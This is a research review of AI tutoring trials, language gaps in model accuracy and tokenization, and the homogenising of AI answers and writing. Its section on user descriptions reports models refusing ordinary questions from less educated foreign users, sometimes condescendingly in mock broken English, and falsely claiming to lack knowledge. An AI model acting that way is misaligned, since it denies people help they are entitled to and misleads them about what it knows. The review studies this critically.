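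The effect comes from the trial, but the normal yearly gain comes from *Equivalent Years of Schooling* (Evans and Yuan, 2019), which estimated it from reading tests that adults took in five low- and middle-income countries. Evans and Yuan compared adults with more and less schooling, and found that a difference of one standard deviation (SD) in reading went with 4.7 to 6.8 years of school. One year of school therefore corresponded to between 0.15 and 0.21 SD. Dividing Google's 0.258 SD by these two figures gives a range of 1.2 to 1.7 years.

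The answer changes a great deal with the yearly gain. The rows for 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 in this table are invented for comparison.

| Assumed gain in a normal year | Nigeria, English (0.238 SD) | Sierra Leone, mathematics (0.258 SD) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 SD | 2.4 years | 2.6 years |
| 0.15 SD | 1.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.21 SD | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 0.30 SD | 0.8 years | 0.9 years |
| 0.50 SD | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |

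The same effect converts into more "years" of schooling where pupils normally learn less in a year, so a large number partly reflects how little ordinary schooling achieves. In Sierra Leone, the control classes improved by only 0.007 SD between the two tests, which is indistinguishable from zero, so dividing by it would give a meaningless number of terms or years. In Ghana, the control group gained 2.12 marks between tests. Henkel and colleagues used that gain as their yardstick and suggest that Rori's extra 3.01 marks may equal a year of schooling or more.

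Evans and Yuan's yearly gain is also based on adults' reading, and Google applied it to mathematics at about age 13. People who stay at school longer may already have been better readers, and adults forget things or go on learning after leaving school. Evans and Yuan acknowledge such problems and say they aren't making a strict causal claim. They meant the conversion to help finance ministers and parents, who can't be expected to know what a standard deviation is. Schleicher's rule for PISA, 20 points to a year, is equivalent to about 0.2 SD, so their range isn't unusual.

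A more serious problem is that the conversion doesn't account for what the test covered. The Middlebury students were 0.21 SD ahead a week after a single 35-minute session. By the same arithmetic, they gained between 1 and 1.4 years of schooling, although they had only learned more about one topic. As with Bloom's students, it is easier to raise scores on a test of recently taught material than on a broad exam. Half the questions in Sierra Leone covered topics from the weeks of the trial, and the main Nigerian test was mostly about the programme's own topics, so a Nigerian pupil who gained "1.5 years" of English hadn't learned the next year and a half of the syllabus.

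The range of 1.2 to 1.7 years also leaves out the uncertainty in the trial itself. Google's confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488 SD, which converts to between about a tenth of a year and more than three years. Google's report describes the average effect more plainly, as enough to move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 past about ten others. That is a good result for eight weeks. De Simone and colleagues report that large reviews of trials in poorer countries find a median effect of about 0.1 SD.

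De Simone and colleagues estimate that each session attended added about 0.031 SD. At that rate, a pupil who attended two sessions a week for a school year, 72 in all, would gain 2.2 SD, more than Bloom claimed for a human tutor. This assumes that later sessions help as much as early ones, which a six-week trial cannot show. De Simone and colleagues also estimate that the programme would raise each pupil's lifetime income by $7,767 to $12,517, using wage data from Kenya and assuming that the gain in English lasts through a 40-year career.

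### What 52 studies find together

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University updated *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a review of AI research relevant to schools. Their collection held 1,686 papers by the end of June. Only 52 met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect, up from 20 in the March edition. Most of the rest describe how people use AI, or compare groups that may have differed from the start.

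The latest round covered 868 new papers, of which 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments, which compare groups that weren't randomly assigned but are similar enough to be informative. Screening by a language model left 97 papers for human reviewers, who accepted 32. Most papers in the collection haven't been reviewed by a journal yet, and the automatic screening may have missed some good ones.

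Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than to produce work, but that neither use has consistent effects. Several studies are consistent with the Turkish result. Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but then did worse on a surprise test. In Canada, beginners who had AI write complete programs did well on the programming task but understood little of what they had handed in.

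An American study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, found signs of the same thing outside an experiment. It used records from a mathematics website that had word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, and graph problems, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the word problems than on the graph problems, and in supervised tests they did worse on word problems relative to graph problems. A general decline in students' effort or ability should have affected both kinds of problem about equally. FutureEd, which dates the paper to June 2026, notes that a single study can't settle how much harm AI is doing.

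However, students don't always learn more from hints than from answers. In one trial with American college students, those who got the correct answer and an explanation straight away learned more than those whose chatbot withheld the answer and offered encouragement and hints. A trial in German schools found no difference between an ordinary chatbot and one that also gave advice on how to study. The teachers' guidance in GPT Tutor may therefore have mattered as much as its refusal to give answers. How a school uses the tool also matters. On an American mathematics platform, an AI tutor helped pupils with the material they practised only when they had to get three questions in a row right before moving on.

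Many trials also test assistants under much closer supervision than most pupils have. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial of a Google model with 165 pupils, in which 17 experienced teachers both tutored pupils themselves and supervised the AI. Walker and colleagues describe how the teachers checked each of the AI's messages before a pupil saw it. This is sensible with children, but it requires staff that poorer school systems lack.

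One study in the review is relevant to the Sierra Leonean teachers who looked things up on WhatsApp. Researchers in Turkey gave secondary school teachers an AI tool for their own work. Their pupils' test scores didn't change overall, but the pupils became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the tool. Scores fell among pupils whose teachers had been less effective beforehand. The results may not apply in Sierra Leone, where teachers mostly asked for facts. The Turkish teachers mostly had the tool write materials, which they used with few changes. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that an assistant that helps a teacher also helps the class.

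The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* reached a similar overall view. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* reports that students often produce better work with AI, but the gains tend to disappear, and sometimes reverse, once students lose access to it. The positive results from Sierra Leone and Middlebury are exceptions that show this loss isn't inevitable.

### Where trials and surveys agree

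PISA 2025 found lower science scores among students who have AI draft or summarise for them, but no such gap for those who use it weekly "to help me learn". The trials show a similar contrast between having AI produce work and getting its help with the work. These results make it more likely that AI causes some of the PISA gap, though they don't show how much. They are weaker support than they appear, because students in most of these studies, as in PISA, chose how to use the assistant. The Turkish trial is one of the few that randomly assigned pupils to a chatbot that gave answers or one that gave hints.

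Students also tend to like AI, in both trials and surveys. At Middlebury, students with access to it enjoyed the task 11 per cent more. But Walker and colleagues found several trials in which students with AI had a better experience but learned no more than those without it. This is another reason to doubt surveys in which students say AI has improved their learning.

Neither kind of evidence shows much about long-term effects. Walker and colleagues found some gains that lasted between three days and a week, but no evidence yet on whether they last longer. They also found little new evidence on whether AI narrows or widens gaps between students. Learner dependence might take years to develop, as pupils reach harder topics without the groundwork, or it might fade as they find that copying doesn't help them. The Ghanaian trial is the longest of those described here, but its pupils had Rori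 for the whole period between the two tests, so it doesn't show how much they remembered a year after they stopped using it.

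## Tests of answer quality across languages and kinds of user

Pupils in the Nigerian and Sierra Leonean trials used their assistants in English. Many other people would rather ask in Yoruba, Bengali or Amharic, or have to ask in English even though they don't write it well. Researchers test whether these people get equally good answers by asking a model the same questions in several languages, or by changing what the questions reveal about the person asking.

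### Training text and tokens

Stanford University (2025) reports that models do worse outside English mainly because good training text is scarce. The number of people who speak a language doesn't reliably predict how much text is available. Models work less well in Vietnamese, which has 97 million speakers, than in English, and worse still in Nahuatl, a Mexican language with 1.5 million speakers.

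A model can often use facts it learned in one language to answer questions in another. If its training text explained photosynthesis in English and it has learned enough Swahili, it can usually explain it in Swahili. So a wrong answer in Swahili may mean that the model handles Swahili badly, or that the fact was missing from its training text in every language.

Some languages are also at a disadvantage before the model processes the text. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, using a fixed list of letter sequences that were common in a sample of writing. Because English dominates such samples, most common English words are a single token. The tokenizer breaks words from languages that are rarer in the sample into fragments, sometimes single bytes, the units in which computers store text. A Telugu letter takes three bytes, so it can become as many as three tokens.

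*Double Jeopardy and Climate Impact in the Use of Large Language Models* (Solatorio, Vicente and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that takes 49 tokens in English and 360 in Telugu, although the Telugu version has fewer characters. Developers usually pay by the token. At $2.50 per million tokens, sending a million such sentences to a model would cost $122.50 in English and $900 in Telugu. A model that can take in 128,000 tokens at once could fit about 2,600 such sentences in English but only 355 in Telugu.

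Newer tokenizers are much fairer. With GPT-4's tokenizer, about 1.5 billion people in lower-middle-income countries, or 36 per cent of the population there, spoke a language that needed four to six times as many tokens as English. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the share fell to about 1 per cent.

*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) counted tokens in 120 short pieces of programming help for beginners. The table gives each language's count as a multiple of the English count.

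| Language | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 1.44 | 1.70 | 3.86 |
| Bengali | 1.56 | 4.50 | 4.44 |
| Hindi | 1.72 | 4.86 | 5.20 |
| Tamil | 2.09 | 6.55 | 6.57 |
| Yoruba | 2.37 | 3.18 | 3.33 |

Qwen and Mistral are open models, which a school without reliable internet could run on its own computer. But a tutor that had to generate six or seven times as many tokens in Tamil would be very slow. Script isn't the whole explanation, judging by the figures for Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet with accents and dots under some letters. Only the Bengali and Hindi translations were thoroughly checked by speakers of the language.

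Somide (2026) tested newer open models in *The African Language Tax*. Amharic took 7.4 times as many tokens per word as English with GPT-5's tokenizer, but only 2.5 times as many with the tokenizer of Google's open Gemma 4. Hausa took only 1.35 times as many as English with GPT-5's tokenizer and 1.5 times as many with Gemma 4's.

Languages fit different amounts of meaning into a word, so Somide isn't quite right to treat these ratios of tokens per word as the relative number of tokens needed to express the same meaning. Suppose a sentence has 20 words in English and 12 in Amharic. At Somide's rates of 1.22 and 8.97 tokens per word, it takes about 24 tokens in English and 108 in Amharic, which is 4.4 times as many rather than 7.4. Somide's ratio for Yoruba, 1.85, may instead be too low, since Roy and colleagues got 2.37 when they compared whole passages on the same tokenizer.

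A pupil on a free plan doesn't pay this cost, but it matters to anyone who runs a service like the one in Sierra Leone.

Splitting words into fragments (tokens) might also make answers worse. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on exam questions in five subjects and 16 African languages, and compared accuracy with tokens per word. In all 50 comparisons, accuracy tended to be lower in languages that needed more tokens, but only 12 of the results were still statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Languages that need more tokens also tend to have less training text, so Lundin and colleagues can't tell which of the two lowers accuracy.

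### How far the gap has closed

Models do worse on the same exam questions when the questions are in African languages. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent.

| Model | English | French | Average of 16 African languages | Gap between English and African languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 90.6% | 88.8% | 75.6% | 15.0 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90.0% | 87.4% | 67.1% | 22.9 points |
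| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 83.0% | 62.2% | 26.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.8% | 80.8% | 51.1% | 34.7 points |

The best of these models scored almost as well in French as in English, but not in the African languages. GPT-4o was only two points behind o1-preview in English but more than 13 points behind in African languages, so a model's English score is a poor guide to its scores in other languages. The gap between English and African languages was smaller in elementary mathematics (11 points for o1-preview) than in economics (22 points), perhaps because numbers look the same in every language.

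These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the best current ones may well do better. Evaluations from 2026 still find a gap, though they also tend to cover older models. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compares models on seven tasks in 14 African languages, and every model did better in English than it did on average in the African languages. The hardest task was translating into African languages. Google's Gemini 2.0 did about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English at identifying a text's topic, but that is much easier than writing a clear explanation of a vaccine.

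Solatorio and colleagues tested translation from South Asian languages into English, counting a translation as correct only if it kept every fact and detail. GPT-4o correctly translated 67 per cent of sentences from Hindi and 64 per cent from Bengali, compared with 90 per cent from French. It scored 65 per cent on Odia, an Indian language with much less text online, up from 53 per cent for the older GPT-4 Turbo. But it scored only 3 per cent on Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, and 0.1 per cent on Santali, spoken mainly in eastern India. The exact scores are doubtful because GPT-4o also did the marking, but marking errors could not explain the difference between Odia and Santali.

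Recent models still have uneven language skills. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 0.36 and 0.86 on different parts of the test, and GPT-5.4 between 0.36 and 0.84. An average across languages can hide a low score in one of them. MMMLU, a widely used exam test, covers 14 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. If a model scored 90 per cent in 13 of them and 62 per cent in Yoruba, its average would still be 88 per cent.

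Lower accuracy would matter less if a model's confidence showed which answers were likely to be wrong, because a service could then pass doubtful questions to a person. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested fairly small models in 16 African languages, partly on the exam questions that Lundin and colleagues used. Given one right and one wrong answer to those questions, a model was more confident in the right one about 60 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. To make no more errors than in English, a model could have answered only 7.6 per cent of the African-language questions. Confidence may have been a poor guide largely because the questions were harder for the models in those languages, since it was also a poor guide on the hardest English questions.

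### Better Japanese and more users in Japan

The gap with English can close quickly for a language with plenty of text. In scores Microsoft compiled on MMLU, a broad exam, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 70 per cent in English and 50 per cent in Japanese, while the later GPT-4o got 89 and 80. On a harder version of the test, Microsoft reports that GPT-5 got 85 per cent in English and 87 per cent in Japanese.

Use of AI in Japan has grown fast too. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of working-age people using it rose by 34 per cent, the third-fastest growth of any economy in Microsoft's ranking. Microsoft's report presents AI's better Japanese as one of the causes, and the accompanying blog post, *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), attributes faster growth in Asia to better language ability only "in part".

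Better Japanese probably helped, but the timing is weak evidence of that. Japan's share rose by 3.4 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, while the share rose by 3.8 points in Ireland, 3.3 in the United Kingdom and 3.0 in the United States, where there was no language gap to close. Japan's proportional growth was faster because it started from a lower level, but something other than language was clearly attracting users in all four countries. Microsoft calls Japan's rise more than three times the global average, but its world figure rose by 1.5 points, so Japan's rise was a little over twice the average.

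The dates don't match closely either. Much of the improvement in Japanese came by August 2024, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025, several months before the jump in early 2026. People may take time to notice that a tool has improved, so the delay doesn't rule out language as a cause. But Microsoft also mentions new national policies and a wider choice of AI products, which could also have caused the jump.

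A better test would compare people within Japan. If language was the obstacle, use should have risen fastest among those who read little English. But the result might not apply in Nigeria, where people who can't afford an internet connection couldn't use an assistant even if its Yoruba were perfect.

### Questions in imperfect English

People may switch to English if an AI assistant works badly in their own language. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied what happens when that English is not fluent. They took real requests written in Chinese and had a model translate them into English at skill levels from very poor to excellent. They then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models and had another model rate the replies.

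The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their replies, but better-written requests got better answers. Each of several components of writing skill had a four-point scale, and one more point on a component went with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. Answers from a model ten times larger were about 0.21 points better. Zhou and colleagues call the effect of writing skill substantial.

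That seems fair for someone who is weak on several components at once, but some of the effect isn't about language. One of the strongest components was "content", meaning how fully the request develops its ideas, and a vague request would get a worse answer from a human expert too. Grammar mattered much less. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with nearly the same meaning, those with better grammar got slightly worse answers. So a pupil who types a clumsy but specific question may lose very little. But all the requests were for writing tasks such as emails and stories, so the study doesn't measure how often the answers contained factual errors.

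### When the assistant knows who is asking

A model's answer can also depend on what it has been told about the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, asked the same 1,817 multiple-choice questions with different short self-descriptions of the user before each one. One described a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate. Another described Alexei, from a small Russian village, who had little schooling and liked fishing and repairing old cars.

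In one experiment, the user descriptions listed the same hobbies in nearly the same wording but differed in schooling and country. The table gives the share of science exam questions that each model got right.

| | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 (8B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No description | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
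| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude did far worse for the less educated Iranian than for anyone else. GPT-4's scores hardly changed, although in another experiment they fell by two or three points when the user had little schooling. Llama 3's scores don't fit the paper's title well, because it did badly for the educated American too. Any description of the user seems to have lowered its scores.

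Claude also refused to answer 10.9 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent when the prompt did not describe the user. For example, it declined to tell one such user on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, though it answered other users correctly. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 44 per cent of the refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, and some were written in imitation broken English.

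Few people introduce themselves like this before asking a science question, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept that their descriptions were caricatures. But assistants increasingly retain what users told them in earlier conversations, which makes the test more realistic than it sounds.

These models were from 2024. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, ran a similar test on somewhat newer models, using five sets of factual questions. When the user's description had nothing to do with the question, accuracy on trivia questions fell from 88 to 60 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3, but only from 92.8 to 92.3 for its successor, Sonnet 3.5. DeepSeek R1's accuracy didn't change. On medical research questions, accuracy fell even for the newer models, from 53 to 44 per cent for Sonnet 3.5 and from 49 to 45 for Llama 4.

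The older model often replied that it had no relevant knowledge, even when it had answered the same question correctly without the description of the user. For example, it gave this reply to a "professional swimmer from Colombia" who asked who invented the hovercraft.

Akpinar and colleagues also varied the user's reading level. On the medical questions, Sonnet 3 scored 41 per cent for advanced readers and 31 per cent for beginners. Sonnet 3.5 scored 52 and 51 per cent, but still had a five-point gap on very hard science questions. The models often did slightly better for a school pupil working on the topic than for a senior expert, so being young was not a disadvantage in itself.

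The problem therefore shrank considerably within about a year, at least for these models. Akpinar and colleagues instructed every model to be an objective question-answering assistant, which reduced the effect. An assistant without such an instruction might do worse. Neither study covers the models most people use now or follows real users with little schooling.

### Facts that few people have written down

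An assistant that writes perfect English can still be wrong about the place where the user lives. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rarely mentioned facts, describes a test of everyday knowledge in which models did well on questions about the United States and much worse on questions in Amharic about Ethiopia. The two sets of questions differed in both country and language, so either could be the cause.

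*Afri-MCQA* (2026) helps to separate gaps in knowledge from difficulty with the language. Even in English, open models did much better on general exam questions than on questions about African culture. They therefore lacked some of the knowledge itself, though the culture questions also involved pictures, which may have made them harder. Accuracy fell further when the questions were in African languages.

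Local gaps can occur in a well-documented language too. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) compares models with human players on Japanese quiz questions. The models did much worse when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, while the human players did about as well with or without one.

None of these tests covers school syllabuses, crops or national law, but the same problem probably affects all three. Few web pages mention the local name of a cassava pest or last year's change to a land law, and an assistant may give a better-documented foreign answer instead. Suppose a mother in Malawi asks when her son should have his second dose of measles vaccine. American doctors usually give it between the ages of four and six, while many African countries give it in the second year of life. An answer based on the American schedule could leave the boy less protected for years.

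Outside raters, like those in the Sierra Leone study, would miss many errors of this kind. To find these errors, local teachers, farm advisers and lawyers would have to write the questions as well as mark the answers.

An education ministry or health service could give the assistant its own syllabus or vaccination schedule, which would be much cheaper than training a new model. The Japanese result suggests that adding local facts to Wikipedia might also help, but subjects without an entry usually get little coverage elsewhere on the web, so a new entry might not be enough.

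## Studies of sameness in answers and writing, and of the public sources behind them

Even if an assistant were equally accurate in every language, its users might all get much the same answer. Homogenisation covers three claims: that assistants' answers are alike, that people who write with AI come to write alike, and that answers lean towards the values of some countries. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, an assistant could write a different story for every user but set them all in New York. Each claim therefore needs its own measurement.

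### How alike the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how similar AI models' answers are when a request is open-ended, meaning it has many good answers. They picked 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4 and put each to more than 70 models, 50 times per model. Their main results cover 25 of the models.

To compare two answers, they used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists, *a* and *b*, is:

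similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Each list describes an arrow. To get *a* · *b*, the program multiplies each number in the first list by the matching number in the second and adds up the results. |*a*| is the length of the first arrow. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. The lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), for example, score 0.8. Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs, and a model's score on a question is the average over all of them.

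Within a single model, average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between two different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies, also used several of the same phrases to advertise iPhone cases.

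In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured how similar answers to the same question score when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that two answers are four-fifths the same. The least similar models in *Artificial Hivemind* were no more alike, on average, than two answers expressing different ideas. Answers to unrelated questions score about 0.11, but almost any two answers to the same question will score higher because they share a topic. Jiang and colleagues themselves call their figure for random pairs only a reference for the scale.

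Some sameness remains after this correction. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of Jiang and colleagues' pairs, even under a setting meant to increase variety.

The sameness is easier to see in the metaphors than in the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. About 80 per cent of the answers included a river, so two users who each got one at random would have a 65 per cent chance of both getting a river. Of the answers Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 open models, 90 per cent included a river. But answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so this example exaggerates how alike answers usually are.

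People have also compared time to a river since ancient Greece. Neither study measured how varied human answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with people recruited online, but did not use the results because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

### Whether the sameness matters

Textbooks and search results already standardised what people read before assistants existed. To show that assistants have reduced variety, researchers would have to compare their answers with what the same people would otherwise have read, and neither study did this.

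Users can also ask for something different. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea's share of the answers that the labelling model could classify fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and many more answers couldn't be classified. So a better prompt spreads answers out but may not produce many new ideas, and it helps only if someone thinks to use it. Companies could add such instructions themselves, and Jiang and colleagues want them to preserve variety in training too, so that users don't have to do anything.

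Users usually want assistants to give the same correct answer to a factual question, such as why people need a second dose of measles vaccine. Jiang and colleagues left out requests with a single right answer, which made up about a quarter of those they sorted. Of the open-ended requests, 58 per cent asked for creative writing and 24 per cent for an explanation of a concept (a request could count as both). Their results are therefore mostly about slogans and stories, and don't establish that assistants leave out schools of thought on a subject such as inflation. Agreement on facts becomes a problem when the shared answer is wrong, because a user who checks one assistant against another will take the second answer as confirmation.

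Tuning may be one cause of the sameness. Companies often tune models with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human raters. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and found that reward models' scores matched people's ratings less well when the answers were about equally good. If a reward model scores one of ten equally good answers above the rest, tuning could make an assistant give that answer every time. But some of the drop in agreement is inevitable, because answers of similar quality leave less difference for any scorer to detect.

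### Indian and American writers

An assistant that gives similar answers doesn't necessarily make people write alike, because people can ignore or rewrite its suggestions. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this in a randomised experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who did paid online studies. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly chosen participants got suggestions from GPT-4o. Each suggestion was at most ten words long and appeared in grey after the writer's own words, and the writer could press a key to accept it.

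| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often a program could tell which country the writer was from, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 54% | 44% |
| Average time per text, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per text, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |

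The result for emails is the most striking, because the program could hardly tell the two groups apart when they wrote with AI. It was right 60 per cent of the time, while always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55 per cent of the time. An email asking for leave doesn't mention things like biryani or Diwali that could identify the writer, so the AI's suggestions seem to have changed style as well as subject. Correcting the Indians' grammar doesn't seem to explain this, since errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

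Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's texts written with AI to the other group's texts written without it, to find out whose style had shifted. With AI, the Indians' writing moved 0.22 standard deviations towards the Americans' natural style, and the Americans' moved 0.12 towards the Indians'. The suggestions also made people's writing more like that of others from their own country.

The changes in content are in the same direction but are based on very few people. GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi first as a favourite food, and three Indians wrote about sushi with AI, while none did without it. It also always suggested Christmas first as a festival, but the share of Indians who wrote about Christmas was barely higher with AI (5 in 36) than without it (3 in 24). Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while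 those who used AI wrote more about family gatherings and "joyous celebrations".

Agarwal and colleagues write that Americans gained more from the suggestions, but this is true only of the time saved per accepted suggestion. Indians accepted more suggestions, and their total time fell by 35 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for Americans. This difference could easily be due to chance.

The experiment is good evidence that suggestions can make writing more alike, but its statistics overstate how certain this is, because the similarity test treats nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as separate observations when they came from 118 people. The experiment also tested unrequested suggestions in the middle of a sentence, and the effect may differ when people ask an assistant to write for them. Someone who asks for a piece about Diwali as her family in Kerala celebrates it has already supplied the local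 detail, but if she asks for a complete essay without such detail, she might end up with even less of her own in it.

### Whose values the answers resemble

Researchers measure a model's cultural lean by giving it questions from international surveys and comparing its answers with people's. Many use the World Values Survey, which has asked people in about 120 countries and territories about religion, family, politics and work. Answers to ten of its questions place each country on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and political participation.

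Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put these questions to five OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. When the prompt named no country, all five gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland on the map and 4.10 from Jordan.

They then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4o, this reduced the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and improved the match for 71 per cent of countries. Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43, so naming the country can also make a good match much worse.

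More recent models improve more when given a country's name. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 40 countries. They scale the map differently, so their distances can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, but naming the country cut the average distance by 61 to 71 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for GPT-4o. Better models may not be the only reason, because Daryani and colleagues asked what share of a population would choose each answer, which may be easier than answering as a typical person.

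When the prompt named no country, these models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from the average country. A model that always gave the world average would have been 0.40 away, so the models' default answers are not a neutral middle position. When the prompt named a country, the answers on average best matched surveys from 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five places the models got most wrong.

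Naming a country in the prompt brings a model's answers closer to that country's values much more than asking in its language does. In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Rigouts Terryn and Bulté put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages. Naming a culture in an English prompt worked as well as naming it in the local language. Whatever the prompt, the answers leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, so "Western" describes the lean only roughly.

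In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) separately tested several ways of mentioning a country, using 101 survey questions and 13 combinations of country and language. The table shows how far each prompt moved answers towards those of local people, compared with asking in English without naming a country. A minus sign means the answers moved further away. The starting distance from local people's answers was 0.31 to 0.37.

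| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local language, no country | −0.005 | −0.010 | +0.012 | −0.034 |
| "The user is from this country" | +0.007 | +0.018 | +0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as a person from this country" | +0.031 | +0.019 | +0.059 | +0.020 |
| "Predict what a person from this country would answer" | +0.073 | +0.019 | +0.075 | +0.034 |

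The second row is closest to ordinary use, since an assistant may know where a user lives, and it shows very little change. Even in the best result, the distance fell by only about a fifth. However, no prompt could have removed it entirely, because each model gave one answer per question, while people in a country disagree. If 62 per cent of Kenyans answer yes to a question, a model that answers yes is still 0.38 away from them.

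Assistants' survey answers are an imperfect guide to how they treat users. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes evidence that these answers shift with the wording of the questions and options. People also rarely ask an assistant to fill in a survey. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) instead asked three assistants for advice on ten personal dilemmas, on behalf of users from ten countries. Jeripity Venkata had two other models score the advice from 1 (family and community first) to 5 (the individual first), and compared the scores with answers to related survey questions, converted to the same scale.

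On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers, and for Nigeria it was 1.85 points more. The gap was widest on women's careers after marriage and on arranged marriage. The advice on challenging a manager was slightly more deferential than expected from the surveys.

Japan was the only country for which the advice was less individualist than the survey answers, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes. A simpler explanation may be that the assistants gave nearly the same advice everywhere, which would produce this pattern because Japan had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries and Nigeria the least. The size of the gaps is also doubtful, because a point on a survey question about divorce may not equal a point on a model's rating of marriage advice.

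It is also unclear whether closing the gap would be an improvement. A Nigerian woman who asks whether to keep her job after marrying may disagree with most of her compatriots, in which case an assistant that followed the national average would give her worse advice. She could reasonably want advice that takes account of her family's likely reaction and leaves the choice to her. National values hardly matter for a question about photosynthesis.

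### Readers who no longer visit

Much of AI assistants' knowledge comes from text that people publish for free, and assistants may now be drawing readers away from it. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) compared Wikipedia articles that resemble what ChatGPT would write with articles that don't. According to Columbia Business School, overall traffic to Wikipedia stayed steady after ChatGPT's launch, but readership of the similar articles dropped noticeably. Editing of those articles may also have declined, though the evidence is less conclusive.

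Lyu and colleagues attribute the decline to selective substitution, meaning that people skip Wikipedia where ChatGPT offers something comparable and keep using it elsewhere. Their comparison of articles that ChatGPT imitates well with those it doesn't supports this better than a fall in total traffic would, because a general loss of interest in Wikipedia should have affected both groups. But a change in search results could also have reduced traffic to the articles ChatGPT imitates well, since these are probably also the easiest for search engines to summarise.

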